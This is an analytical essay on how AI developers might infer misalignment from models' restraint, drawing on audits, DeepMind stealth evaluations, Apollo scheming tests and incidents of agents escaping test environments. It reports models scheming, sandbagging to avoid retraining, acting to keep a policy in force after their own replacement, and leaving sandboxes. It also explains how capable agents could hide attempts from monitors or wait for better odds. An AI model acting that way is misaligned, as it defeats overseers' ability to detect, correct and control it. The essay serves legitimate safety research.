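The model is least useful for patient agents, whose restraint is hard to interpret. Its uncooperative AIs misbehave at some rate in every generation, without weighing their chance of success or waiting for a better one. A series of agents that did nothing wrong until they could win would leave the visible rate of misbehaviour at zero. EleutherAI also treats all of today's misbehaviour as if it could spread to later systems, which it says is not yet true. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5 percent.

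### Auditing old models with new tools

As its main practical proposal, EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* recommends that developers keep old models' weights, testing software and usage records, and audit those models again whenever better tools appear.

These audits would help account for the effects of retraining. Anthropic's model cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include scores for misaligned behaviour from audits built on a toolkit called Petri. EleutherAI compared successive models on the same audit and found that the gap between their scores and the best possible value halved about every four months. Anthropic may have been removing the misbehaviour, or its models may have been getting better at avoiding what the audit could detect. An old model's result on a new audit is easier to interpret, because the audit did not exist when the model was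 trained.

EleutherAI followed the same model from one card to the next and found that its score tended to get worse. The model had not changed, so the newer audits apparently found problems that the older ones had missed. But Anthropic also changed the AI models that graded the results, so some of the difference may come from stricter grading.

If audits keep improving, the amount of misbehaviour they find in an old model should eventually level off. Suppose the original audit of a model found misbehaviour in 2 percent of tasks, and later audits level off at 5 percent. The original audit then caught about 40 percent of the misbehaviour. Overseers could use a series of such figures to estimate how much their current audit is missing in the newest model, though always with a delay. They would also have to be sure that the findings had levelled off because little was left to find, not because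 auditing had stopped improving.

The engineer with five silent generations could use the same approach on her old logs. If she learned that her monitors caught only half of all attempts, she would have to lower her ratio from 3.5 to 1.8 with separate thresholds, or from 1.7 to 1.4 with a shared one. If she then searched all five years of logs with a tool that could recognise every attempt and found none, she could restore the original figures. With a shared threshold, there would still be a 38 percent chance that the agents were misaligned, because even a perfect search can't show what an agent would have done with a higher chance of success than it ever had.

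## Whether generations near the threshold are the most informative

Since a clean record can't show what an agent would do if it had a better chance of succeeding, the engineers should want records from agents whose odds were fairly good. An agent has little reason to try defecting if it would almost certainly fail, and it is too dangerous to learn from if it would almost certainly succeed. The generations in between therefore seem the most informative and the ones developers should examine hardest, but this depends on how detection changes as agents become more capable and on which threshold we mean.

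### Three thresholds

A generation is near-threshold when its capability is close to the *success threshold*, the level at which a defection would have an even chance of working. A misaligned AI also has an *attempt threshold*, q*, the lowest chance of success, by its own estimate, at which it would try to defect. The *hiding threshold* is the capability at which it could reliably conceal its aims and attempts from its overseers.

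Successive generations of AI can cross these thresholds in different orders. Suppose misaligned coding agents would start trying to escape in the second generation, could hide reliably from the fifth, and would probably succeed from the seventh. The engineers would then have three generations of clumsy attempts to learn from. Now suppose the agents could hide from the second generation but would not try to escape until the fifth. The engineers would probably see nothing. If they saved their closest examination for the sixth generation because it was nearest to success, they would be examining agents that could fool them, as every generation since the second could.

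### Constant and falling detection

The value of a generation's silence as evidence depends on a × d, the probability of an attempt times the chance of detecting it. If the engineers catch half of all attempts however capable the agent is, d stays fixed while a rises with q. Silence then becomes steadily better evidence as q rises, with no peak at middle values of q.

The shape of the threshold distribution, F(q), affects where the evidence grows fastest. An engineer who expects most thresholds to lie between 0.3 and 0.5 learns a lot from seeing no defection as q rises through that range, and little more afterwards. But on these assumptions, a higher q never makes the absence of defection weaker evidence.

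But more capable agents are probably harder to catch. The connection is especially close for a secret theft, which succeeds only if nobody notices it. If p is the chance of success, the chance of detection is at most 1 − p. Suppose d = 1 − q, p = q, and the engineer considers all thresholds equally likely, so that a = q. Then a × d = q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5.

| q | Ratio from silence if d is always 0.5 | Ratio from silence if d = 1 − q |
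|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 1.10 |

At q = 0.1, the engineers would catch nearly any attempt, but the agent would probably not make one. At q = 0.9, the agent would probably make an attempt, but the engineers would probably miss it. The middle generation is also the most likely to give a clear warning. The chance that the engineers catch a misaligned agent is a × d, which is 25 percent at q = 0.5 and 9 percent at both q = 0.1 and q = 0.9.

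The peak moves if the engineer expects thresholds to be mostly low or mostly high. Silence is most informative at q = 1/3 if F(q) = √q, which puts more thresholds at low values, and at q = 2/3 if F(q) = q², which puts more at high values.

There may also be no peak below certain success. If detection falls more slowly, as d = 1 − cq, the product a × d peaks at q = 1/(2c), which is below 1 only if c is more than one half. So if overseers would still catch at least half the attempts of an agent that was certain to succeed, detecting no defection would be most informative for such an agent. This could be true of an escape that engineers discover the next morning. The argument that intermediate chances of success are the most informative is therefore stronger for secret defections than for conspicuous ones.

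Detection could also fall suddenly. Suppose the engineers catch 90 percent of attempts until q reaches 0.2, where the agents cross the hiding threshold, and only 10 percent after that. Silence gives a ratio of 1.22 just below the threshold and 1.02 just above it, and the ratio rises only to 1.10 even at q = 0.9. The best generation to examine would then have about a 20 percent chance of success, which most people would not call close to succeeding.

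### Locating the attempt threshold

The engineers may already be fairly sure that an agent is misaligned and want to know what odds it would accept. This resembles a familiar problem in educational testing. A teacher learns little about a good student from a question that almost everyone gets right, or from one that nobody can answer. Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many standardised tests, makes this precise. If P is the probability of a correct answer and k is the slope of the logistic curve that relates it to ability, the information from one question is

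k² × P × (1 − P)

The information a question gives is highest at P = 0.5 and approaches zero when the answer is nearly certain either way. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, use this theory to test language models. Their procedure repeatedly picks the most informative question given the current estimate of a model's ability. It ranked models better than random sampling did at the same cost and used only 2 percent of the questions, not counting the work of calibrating the questions first.

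For defection, P becomes the probability of an attempt. The noisy agent tries half the time at its threshold of q = 0.3, 12 percent of the time at q = 0.1, and 88 percent at q = 0.5. Its choices follow a logistic curve with a slope of 10, so one opportunity gives 25 units of information at q = 0.3 and about 10.5 at q = 0.1 or 0.5. The standard error of the estimated threshold is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. To reduce it to 0.05, the engineers would need 16 opportunities at q = 0.3 or about 38 at q = 0.1.

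If the agent chooses without noise, the best test is at the median of F. If all thresholds are equally likely, the engineers should start at q = 0.5 and move to 0.25 if the agent tries, or to 0.75 if it doesn't. Each test halves the range. But if they have reason to think the threshold is between 0.8 and 1, they should start at 0.9. The most informative point is where they are least sure whether the agent will try, which may be far from where they are least sure whether it would succeed.

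This search is less useful for deciding between M and A. An aligned agent has no threshold to find, so the engineers would keep raising q without seeing an attempt. If the agent is misaligned, a single deliberate attempt is enough to show it, and any further tests should take place where the agent can do no harm.

Exam methods also depend on past results. Balkır and colleagues estimate how hard each question is from the scores of earlier models, and the calibration saves more effort than it takes only after about 70 model evaluations. Nobody has a comparable record of deliberate defections. Balkır and colleagues also discard questions on which weaker models do better than stronger ones. Engineers could not safely discard tests on which stronger models defect less often, because those models might have learned to recognise the tests.

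A good set of tests would also soon go out of date. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows that the most informative questions in HellaSwag, a widely used benchmark, change drastically as a model improves. The results would not describe ordinary use either. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that picking informative questions does not produce a representative set, so the share a model passes can differ from its score on the whole benchmark. An agent that defected in half of the tests chosen this way might defect very rarely in ordinary use.

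### Evidence per unit of risk

The most direct way to learn what a misaligned agent would do with a 90 percent chance of escaping is to give it one. Developers therefore have to compare the evidence from a generation with the danger of running it. Suppose again that p = q and that all thresholds are equally likely, and that the engineer starts with a 50 percent chance of M. The chance that the agent is misaligned, tries and succeeds is

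0.5 × q × q = q²/2

If the engineers notice every attempt, including successful ones, seeing no attempt gives a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − q). The natural logarithms of these ratios can be added and compared with the risk. One bit is about 0.69 on this scale.

| q | Ratio from silence | Log evidence | Risk of a successful defection | Log evidence per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.5% | 21 |
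| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 2% | 11 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 0.51 | 8% | 6 |
| 0.6 | 2.50 | 0.92 | 18% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 2.30 | 40.5% | 6 |

The agent at q = 0.4 provides about five times as much evidence as the one at 0.1, but at 16 times the risk. The last column rises slightly as q approaches 1, because seeing no attempt from an agent that would almost surely have tried is very strong evidence. This rise depends on perfect detection. If d falls as 1 − q, seeing no attempt at q = 0.9 is no stronger evidence than at q = 0.1, and the risk is 81 times as high.

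Whether weak generations provide the same evidence at less risk depends on how much successive agents have in common. If each has its own threshold, five silent agents at q = 0.1 provide as much evidence as one at 0.4, with a total risk of about 2.5 percent instead of 8. If they share a threshold, the second to fifth agents add no evidence, and even a hundred agents at q = 0.1 would leave the engineers with a ratio of 1.11 and no information about thresholds above 0.1.

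With a shared threshold, the engineers can still reduce the risk by raising q in small steps. If they want to know whether the threshold is below 0.4 and go straight to an agent with q = 0.4, the risk is 8 percent. If they instead run agents at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and stop as soon as one tries, the total risk is 5 percent, because an agent with a low threshold will usually try while its chance of success is still low. Four silent generations give the same ratio of 1.67 as one silent agent at 0.4. With ever smaller steps, the risk approaches 4 percent, half that of the single jump.

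A patient agent would undermine this plan. If it knows that the company will give its successors better odds of defecting successfully as long as nothing goes wrong, it may hold back at 0.1, even though it would have acted on those odds if it had no later chance. Gradually raising the odds then provides less evidence than the calculation suggests and brings the company closer to the odds the agent was waiting for.

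### How doctors raise a dose

Cancer researchers face a similar choice when they first test a drug on people. They have to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate, but too high a dose can seriously harm someone. *A new function for drug combination dose finding trials* describes this as a trade-off between collective ethics, which favours learning the right dose, and individual ethics, which favours protecting the people in the trial. The comparison with AI is only an analogy, but these researchers have had to work out rules for raising the dose without knowing in advance which doses are dangerous.

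*Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) reviewed 256 trials from 2020 to 2022. The most common way of raising the dose was the "3 + 3" design. Doctors give three patients a low dose, and if none has a severe reaction, they give the next three a higher one. If one patient reacts badly, they try the same dose on three more. If two or more do, they stop raising the dose. Nearly 96 percent of the trials started at the lowest dose under study.

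In about 48 percent of the trials that raised the dose, doctors never reached the highest tolerable dose. They learned that patients could take the last dose they tried, but not how much more would have been safe. Engineers who have seen five silent generations are in much the same position. Results from small groups can also be misleading, since a dose that would severely harm 30 percent of patients still passes about half the time under the 3 + 3 rules.

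Some of the rules come from disasters. According to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, doctors in a 2006 London trial gave six people a dose of an antibody called TGN1412 at the same time. Earlier studies had found no adverse effects at that dose, but all six rapidly became severely ill. European regulators responded with a guideline, which they revised after a volunteer died in a trial in Rennes in 2016. According to *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline*, the revision covers sentinel dosing, in which one person receives the drug before the rest of the group, and fixed waiting periods between later participants.

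A software company could do something similar by running one copy of a new agent for several weeks before running thousands. One copy can't take part in a joint attack, and if it tries to escape, the engineers learn something about all the others. This delays the full rollout, however. The guide *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* advises that a trial performs better when patients are treated one at a time, but that treating several at once can shorten it.

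The analogy fails in an important way because a misaligned agent might hide its reaction to a low dose in the hope of getting a higher one, which a patient's liver can't do. The harm from a bad dose is also limited to the people who took it, whereas a company that gets one step wrong with a sufficiently powerful AI might not get the chance to revise its guidelines.

### Schemers that are hard to catch

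In *Iterated Development and Study of Schemers (IDSS)*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposes a more deliberate progression from weaker to stronger AIs. Schemers are misaligned AIs that pretend to be aligned so they can pursue their own aims later. Researchers would start with AIs only just capable of scheming and design their training to make scheming likely and easy to catch. Studying many examples could help them improve their detection methods. They would then apply these methods to slightly more capable AIs, refine the methods again, and repeat the process until they reached the AIs they are actually worried about.

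This plan needs every step to be small enough that what worked at one level mostly works at the next, so it does not depend on one especially informative generation. Greenblatt compares it to a proof by induction, which can fail at the base case, at the inductive step, or because of a discontinuity between levels. Greenblatt expects most of the trouble at the inductive step. More capable schemers are harder to catch and cost more to experiment on, but weak schemers may have little in common with dangerous ones.

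The problem is worst just below the hiding threshold. Suppose researchers retrain a schemer and want to test whether the training worked. If they caught it in half of its runs before retraining, an unchanged model would produce ten clean runs in a row only about once in a thousand times. If they caught it in 2 percent of its runs, an unchanged model would produce ten clean runs in a row 82 percent of the time, and they would need about 340 in a row to be equally confident that something had changed.

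Even after 340 clean runs, researchers would not know what had changed. The training may have removed the AI's hidden aim, or it may have made the AI slightly better at hiding it, which would be enough for an AI that close to the hiding threshold. Researchers can therefore study schemers most reliably some way below the threshold, but those schemers are also less like the ones that matter.

Greenblatt notes that if detection carries over badly to the next level, methods for making schemers easy to catch might carry over better. Researchers could also compensate by trying to train schemers whose goals differ from those of later models. Such an AI would gain little by leaving the attempt to a successor, so it should accept worse odds and be easier to provoke. However, its behavior would be a poor guide to that of a schemer willing to wait.

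### Raising the believed chance alone

The risk calculations assumed that p and q were equal, but they can differ, and developers can use the difference because the agent acts on q. If developers can hold q at 0.4 while reducing p to 0.05, silence still gives a ratio of 1.67, but the risk falls from 8 percent to 1 percent. If p is zero, as with a planted fake password, the test carries no direct risk.

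Making the agent's opportunity look better than it is would open this gap. So would adding safeguards that the agent doesn't know about, such as a hidden block on the last step of an escape. In either case, an agent with a threshold of 0.3 would reveal itself long before it had a 30 percent chance of succeeding.

Both methods depend on the agent not suspecting that it is being tested. Suppose an opportunity appears to offer a 90 percent chance of escaping, but the agent thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the opportunity is real and expects a fake one to fail. Its q is then 0.45, and the test can't check thresholds above that. If it thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the opportunity is real, its q is 0.09. As models get better at recognising tests, the highest q that developers can create will fall, so developers will be able to check the smallest range of thresholds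 in the models that worry them most.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI that falls for fake options differs from an AI that sees real ones. This is a good reason not to assume that the result will hold for a much more capable successor, but it does less to weaken the result for the model tested. If that model really believed it had a 40 percent chance of succeeding and held back, the engineers have learned something about it, whether or not they could have fooled a better one.

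A company that regularly deceives its AIs about their opportunities will also find it harder to convince them that it will honour a deal. If later models read about these tests in their training data, they may treat real opportunities as fake. That might make them safer for a while, but it would make their restraint weaker evidence.

### What closer scrutiny could involve

Deciding how hard to examine an agent is different from deciding whether to run it. The danger comes from giving the agent its opportunities, and searching the logs afterwards adds almost no further risk. The engineers should therefore concentrate on the agents that a misaligned series would have been most likely to use for an attempt. Suppose a better tool raises d from 0.5 to 0.9. For an agent with an attempt probability of 0.05, the ratio from silence rises only from 1.03 to 1.05. For one with an attempt probability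 of 0.4, it rises from 1.25 to 1.56. On a logarithmic scale, the second gain in evidence is about eleven times the first.

This is a better reason to examine near-threshold generations closely than the claim that a lack of observed defection is always most informative in those generations. It favours examining them over weak generations, but it gives no reason to examine an agent less closely once it is past the middle of the range.

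Smaller steps in capability would also help, because they make capability increases less risky and make a company less likely to skip the middle range in one release if the success curve is steep. But recent progress has made small steps harder to take. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examine OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later stages of training. This loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. To keep the same loss reduction between releases, a company that used to release a model every four months would now have to release and examine one about every 17 days.

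OpenAI's chief scientist published those figures in November as part of a case for pacing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress. They would also set common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, along with models that are more aware of being tested, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). OpenAI would cross that range in about seven weeks at the recent rate, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate.

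Loss is an imperfect measure of the steps that matter here. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per piece and would make them look closer to a fixed limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ considerably in their chances of escaping and their inclination to try.

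Developers could also take longer over each step. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work. As part of this effort, it is moving more than 100 technical staff to other projects. Because the delay comes before training, it gives Anthropic more time only with its existing models.

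Extra time is most useful if the engineers change something. Watching an agent for six more weeks under the same conditions may teach them almost nothing, since an agent that has decided to hold back will probably keep doing so. They would learn more by giving it safe opportunities at different values of q, or by improving their detection, which outside evaluators might help with. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes for AI legislation, including embedding evaluators in AI companies with access like that of employees.

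Finally, companies could preserve their near-threshold models, which would allow new experiments as well as later audits with better tools. Greenblatt expects experiments at any given level of capability to become cheaper over time, so researchers could eventually run far more of them on an old model than its developer could afford at its release. They could put the model back in a copy of its original surroundings. As long as it didn't find out the current date, it would judge its chances of escaping much as it did originally, while newer safeguards kept its actual chance close to zero.

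## What tests and incidents have shown so far

To know which models are near-threshold, developers need to measure what each model could get away with. Google DeepMind has built tests for part of this. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues aim to show that a model could not cause severe harm by scheming even if it were misaligned. If this inability argument holds, p is close to zero for the worst defections, and a developer can deploy the model without first finding out whether it is aligned.

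Phuong and colleagues argue that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm, so they would consider a model that lacks either one safe. The first is basic situational awareness, which means working out relevant facts about its own deployment and using them. The second is stealth at the level of a top human, which they set at the 95th percentile. They chose that level because code review and security monitoring have stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies. They infer that oversight at least as strong should stop an AI of ordinary stealth.

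### Measuring stealth and awareness

In the five stealth challenges, a model must pursue a secret aim set by the researchers while doing an ordinary office task, without raising suspicion. In the eleven awareness challenges, it runs as an agent on a simulated computer and can't finish its task until it notices and deals with a restriction on itself that nobody has told it about. Because the researchers instruct the models to act stealthily or break rules, the results measure ability rather than inclination.

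A model passes an awareness challenge if it succeeds more than 20 percent of the time, and a stealth challenge if it beats the better half of the people who tried the same challenge. The inability argument covers a model and its immediate successors as long as the model passes fewer than four of the five stealth challenges or fewer than nine of the eleven awareness challenges. Phuong and colleagues admit that these limits are somewhat arbitrary.

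Researchers tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, generally with 50 attempts at each challenge. The most capable passed two of the five stealth challenges and three of the eleven awareness challenges, well short of both limits.

In one challenge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got a person to choose the worse of two job applicants without arousing suspicion in 43 percent of attempts. Human saboteurs succeeded in 32 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini succeeded in 35 percent of attempts when a monitor checked only some of its emails. When a less accurate monitor checked all of them, Gemini succeeded in 16 percent and people in 56 percent. Gemini failed all 50 attempts at a challenge that required hiding the traces of sabotage.

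These rates give a rough estimate of p for small covert acts, about 0.35 for the partly monitored emails. If the model knew its odds and all attempt thresholds were equally likely, a would also be 0.35 and d could be at most 0.65, so restraint would favour alignment by a ratio of up to 1.3. A plan that had to succeed against both email monitors would work about 5 percent of the time if the two were independent, and restraint from it would give a ratio of only about 1.05. The models of 2025 therefore had a middling chance of success at some petty defections but a low chance at anything that needed several covert steps.

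But the models often did not know their chances of success. Four of the eleven awareness challenges went unsolved by every model in every attempt, usually because the model never noticed the restriction or never tried to change it. When the researchers told the models about the relevant settings, the models' success rose dramatically. When a model overlooked an opportunity, its failure to act was almost no evidence about its motives.

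The inability argument also assumes that models do their best on the tests. A misaligned model might deliberately underperform, or sandbag, to keep its freedom, and Phuong and colleagues took no measures against this. A model that failed the awareness challenges on purpose would already have the awareness they are meant to detect. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes later checks that found no sandbagging, although Gemini 3 Pro sometimes indicated that it knew its environment was artificial.

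### Awareness rose faster than stealth

Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges that Google used to test it. It did not consistently do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it did much worse on the partly monitored emails.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published three months later, reports that the next release succeeded almost 100 percent of the time on three awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. The best success rates on those three in the original study were 0, 1 and 15 percent. The new model's results on the other challenges were uneven, so it stayed below Google's alert threshold. Its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's.

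Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model card for an August release, reports a further gain in awareness but, again, no clear gain in stealth. The model could tell when it was in a test environment but could not get around the restrictions there.

| Tested | Awareness | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| Best models in the first study | 3 of 11 passed | 2 of 5 passed |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3 of 11 solved | 1 of 4 solved |
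| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Stronger, with nearly 100% on three challenges that earlier models could not solve consistently | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | Stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro | Similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The jump in February shows how quickly success on a particular task can go from rare to almost certain. An engineer who tracked only the number of challenges passed would have seen no progress in awareness from the first study to November 2025, and then three more challenges passed at once.

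A model's restraint is somewhat better evidence of alignment when the model is more aware of its opportunities. Suppose a secret act has a 10 percent chance of success and a 90 percent chance of detection. If a misaligned model notices the opportunity 20 percent of the time and acts on one in ten of those occasions, its chance of acting, a, is 0.02. Restraint is then 1.02 times as likely from an aligned model that never acts as from the misaligned one. If the misaligned model notices the opportunity 90 percent of the time, the ratio rises to about 1.10. This is still weak evidence, because a model that is aware of its situation would also be aware that it would probably get caught.

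Google has changed its rules to prepare for models capable of both stealth and awareness. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "tracked" level of these abilities, at which Google could not rule out that a model without further safeguards would significantly undermine human control. Google accepts a model below this level because it should lack the ability to do much harm. For a model that reaches it, Google may instead rely on safeguards, or on a judgement that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations. That judgement would have to be based on evidence about motive, including restraint. Google is also building up its safeguards. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers a model released in October, lists AI control, with monitoring and prevention, among the mitigations.

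### Do more capable models misbehave more?

In its challenges, Google tells a model to misbehave and measures how well it does so. Apollo Research gives models goals that scheming would help them reach, and counts how often they scheme. Its paper *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) compares models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on simulated tasks. In one setting, the prompt gives the model a goal and adds that nothing else matters. In a milder setting, the prompt only states the goal. One task also has a version with no goal.

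More capable models schemed more on average, whether or not the prompt pushed the goal. But the results varied widely between tasks, and several of the more capable models schemed significantly more than their predecessors on some tasks and significantly less on others. The attempts also became more elaborate. An early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried hard to keep an ethical policy in force after its own replacement, though its plan would probably have failed even in Apollo's simplified environment. A model that tries despite such poor odds is either willing to act on a very low chance of success or misjudges its chances. Overseers benefit from seeing clumsy attempts before competent ones.

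With Anthropic's permission, Apollo compared that snapshot with the version of Opus 4 that Anthropic released. In the milder setting, the released model schemed about half as often overall, scheming less on five tasks and more on one. When Apollo told the models in the prompt that nothing else mattered, the overall rate did not differ significantly, and the released model schemed less on four tasks and more on three. Even in the milder setting, it schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models.

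Apollo had advised Anthropic not to deploy the early snapshot, inside or outside the company, because the snapshot schemed so often. Apollo did not think it was capable of catastrophic harm, and later wrote that it was still unsure whether the advice had been too cautious. It is hard to make a recommendation about a model that is likely to attempt defection but unlikely to succeed, because the model is not very dangerous yet but its successors might be.

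Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts thought that users might occasionally run into this deception, but that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or aware enough of its situation. The testers also found it better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps.

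Later tests of Gemini used a system called Gram, which builds on Petri, the auditing toolkit behind Anthropic's published scores. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that the models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8 percent with an auditor designed for red-teaming (deliberately searching for bad behaviour). Gemini 3 models produced noticeably more reasoning related to scheming than Gemini 2.5 models. In *AM-Bench*, however, OpenAI's newer and larger models misbehaved less often.

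### Motive, competence or prompting

A rising rate of scheming could mean that newer models are more inclined to scheme or that they are better at noticing when scheming would help. Apollo Research warns that its tests mix the two. If one model schemes in 30 percent of runs and another in 70 percent, either cause could explain the whole gap. For example, suppose both models would scheme 75 percent of the time when they noticed that it would help. If the weaker model noticed in 40 percent of runs and the stronger one in 93 percent, they would scheme in 30 percent and about 70 percent of runs, despite being equally inclined to scheme.

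Comparing the two versions of Opus 4 helps to separate these explanations. Snapshots of one model probably differ less in competence than models from different generations do, so the halving in the milder setting probably reflects a change in inclination. Further training can apparently change how a model acts on a goal when nobody tells it to pursue that goal at all costs. Results did not change under the stronger prompt, which suggests that they depend more on the instructions there.

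Prompting and test design have large effects on how models behave. Changing the auditor alone raised Gemini's rate of misbehaviour roughly threefold. Models can also misunderstand the purpose of a test. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes cases in which Gemini reasoned that its environment was contrived and took the undesired action anyway. It usually thought the environment was a puzzle that called for unconventional methods, or a simulation without consequences in which it should play along. A model that believes this isn't knowingly acting against its overseers, because it thinks they want it to act this way. An aligned model might make the same mistake, so the misbehaviour is poor evidence for M.

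More often, recognising a test has the opposite effect. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that it typically made Gemini act more safely. A measured rate of 2 or 3 percent could therefore overstate or understate the rate in real use. Some of the counted cases may also be inconsistency, like that measured by Hägele and colleagues, or detector errors, as when a scoring program wrongly flagged o1.

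The best evidence of motive comes from tests that give the model no goal, and Apollo regards only that version of its test as a clean measure of inclination. In its earlier work on the same task, several models deliberately underperformed to avoid having abilities trained out of them, even though Apollo had given them no goal that underperforming would serve. Taken at face value, this was a small defection that would place those models under M for at least one modest aim, but it would not show that they would try to take over.

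Anthropic (2026) distinguishes two kinds of behavior in its simulations from the summer, which covered models from six developers. In harmful compliance, a model carries out a user's harmful request, while in agentic misalignment it pursues motives of its own. Only agentic misalignment could count as defection, though harmful compliance can be just as damaging.

### Agents that left their test environments

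In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents are more serious than misconduct in a simulated office because the agents affected real computers.

Escapes are direct evidence about the chance that an AI's defection would succeed. An escape shows that the agent had some chance of getting past that particular barrier, whatever the engineers had assumed. It doesn't show that the agent could have stayed free or achieved anything afterwards, which would have taken further steps.

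The escapes are much weaker evidence about motive. Developers normally give an agent a task in a test environment, and a persistent agent may treat the environment's boundary as one more obstacle to finishing the task. An agent that escapes for this reason, knowing that its overseers would object, acts against them but for the purpose they assigned. That is a serious failure of control and judgement, but it is not defection as defined here. It would be defection if the agent used the task as cover for some aim of its own.

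Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an agent is misaligned, and the agent escapes during a test. If an aligned but overeager agent would escape in 2 percent of such tests and a misaligned one in 3 percent, the escape raises the chance of misalignment only to 14 percent. Now suppose she finds in the logs that the agent hid a copy of something it didn't need for its task. If a misaligned agent would do this in 1 percent of tests and an aligned one in 0.01 percent, this evidence alone would raise the chance from 10 percent to 92 percent. The engineer should therefore look closely at what the agent did after it escaped, particularly whether it stopped when the task was finished.

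It would be premature to count the 2026 incidents as failed or successful defections without evidence that the agents had a separate aim. If other agents had noticed the same gap and stayed inside, their restraint is better evidence than their developers had realised, because they had passed up a real opportunity. If they never noticed it, the strength of that evidence doesn't change. Companies can disclose only the escapes they discover, so the number of known incidents is no guide to d. Later models may also read about these escapes in their training data and become more confident that an attempt could work.

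### Two researchers revise their estimates

Despite these cases, many capable models have shown no clear sign of scheming in ordinary training and use, and researchers disagree about how reassuring that is. The 2025 post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* discusses models such as DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length in a scratchpad before answering. These models know a great deal about AI training, have enough room to think about takeover plans, and sometimes cheat on their tasks. In 2022, the author might have thought such models had a non-negligible chance of scheming. Yet their scratchpads show no sign of it in regular training environments, even in R1-Zero, a version trained without pressure to make its scratchpad look harmless.

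The author puts the chance that the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold will scheme at about 15 percent, down from the roughly 25 percent that would have seemed right in 2022. The odds of scheming fall from 1:3 to 3:17, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. If the whole change came from seeing no scheming in the scratchpads of today's reasoning models, a × d would be about 0.47, where a is the chance that today's models would already scheme if those future AIs were going to, and d is the chance that people reading the scratchpads would notice. With d at 0.9, a would have to be 0.52.

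These values are high for models that could not have taken over anything, but they make more sense given that scratchpads can reveal thoughts as well as actions. A schemer that would never act at a low chance of success might still write down its reasons for waiting. Here, a is the probability that a schemer would reason about scheming where people could read it, which could be much higher than the probability that it would act.

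The absence of scheming in scratchpads also need not account for the full ratio, because much of the post explains why the models don't scheme. They learn to reason mostly from human text, which rarely contains people working hard on mathematics problems as part of a secret plot. A few megabytes of transcripts are enough to turn a base model into a reasoning model, so the later training can't have changed it very much. The same weights produce short answers and long reasoning, so a model that is pleasant in one is more likely to be pleasant in the other. Most of the later training teaches better ways to solve problems, and scheming doesn't help with that. If these explanations are right, scheming is less likely in later models built in a similar way, regardless of what anyone has seen in a scratchpad.

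A commenter objected that some OpenAI models reason at length about how their developers will reward them, and that their reasoning became harder to read during training. The author replied that those examples came from prompts that pointed towards scheming, and agreed to limit the claim to regular training environments. The commenter suspected that R1 doesn't scheme because it has no covert goals and doesn't yet work over long enough periods for this to be a problem. On that view, the value of *a* was already low. If it was 0.1, R1's silence would have lowered the estimate only from 25 to 23 percent. Unreadable reasoning would also reduce *d*.

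Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed the step-by-step study of schemers, gave a more guarded account in 2026. He partly agrees that current models are better behaved than some thoughtful researchers had expected, but this hasn't changed his views much, mainly because he had not expected them to scheme. He thinks that in 2024 he would have given a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only about a 2 percent chance of being a schemer. He had written down about 4 percent for a significantly more capable model.

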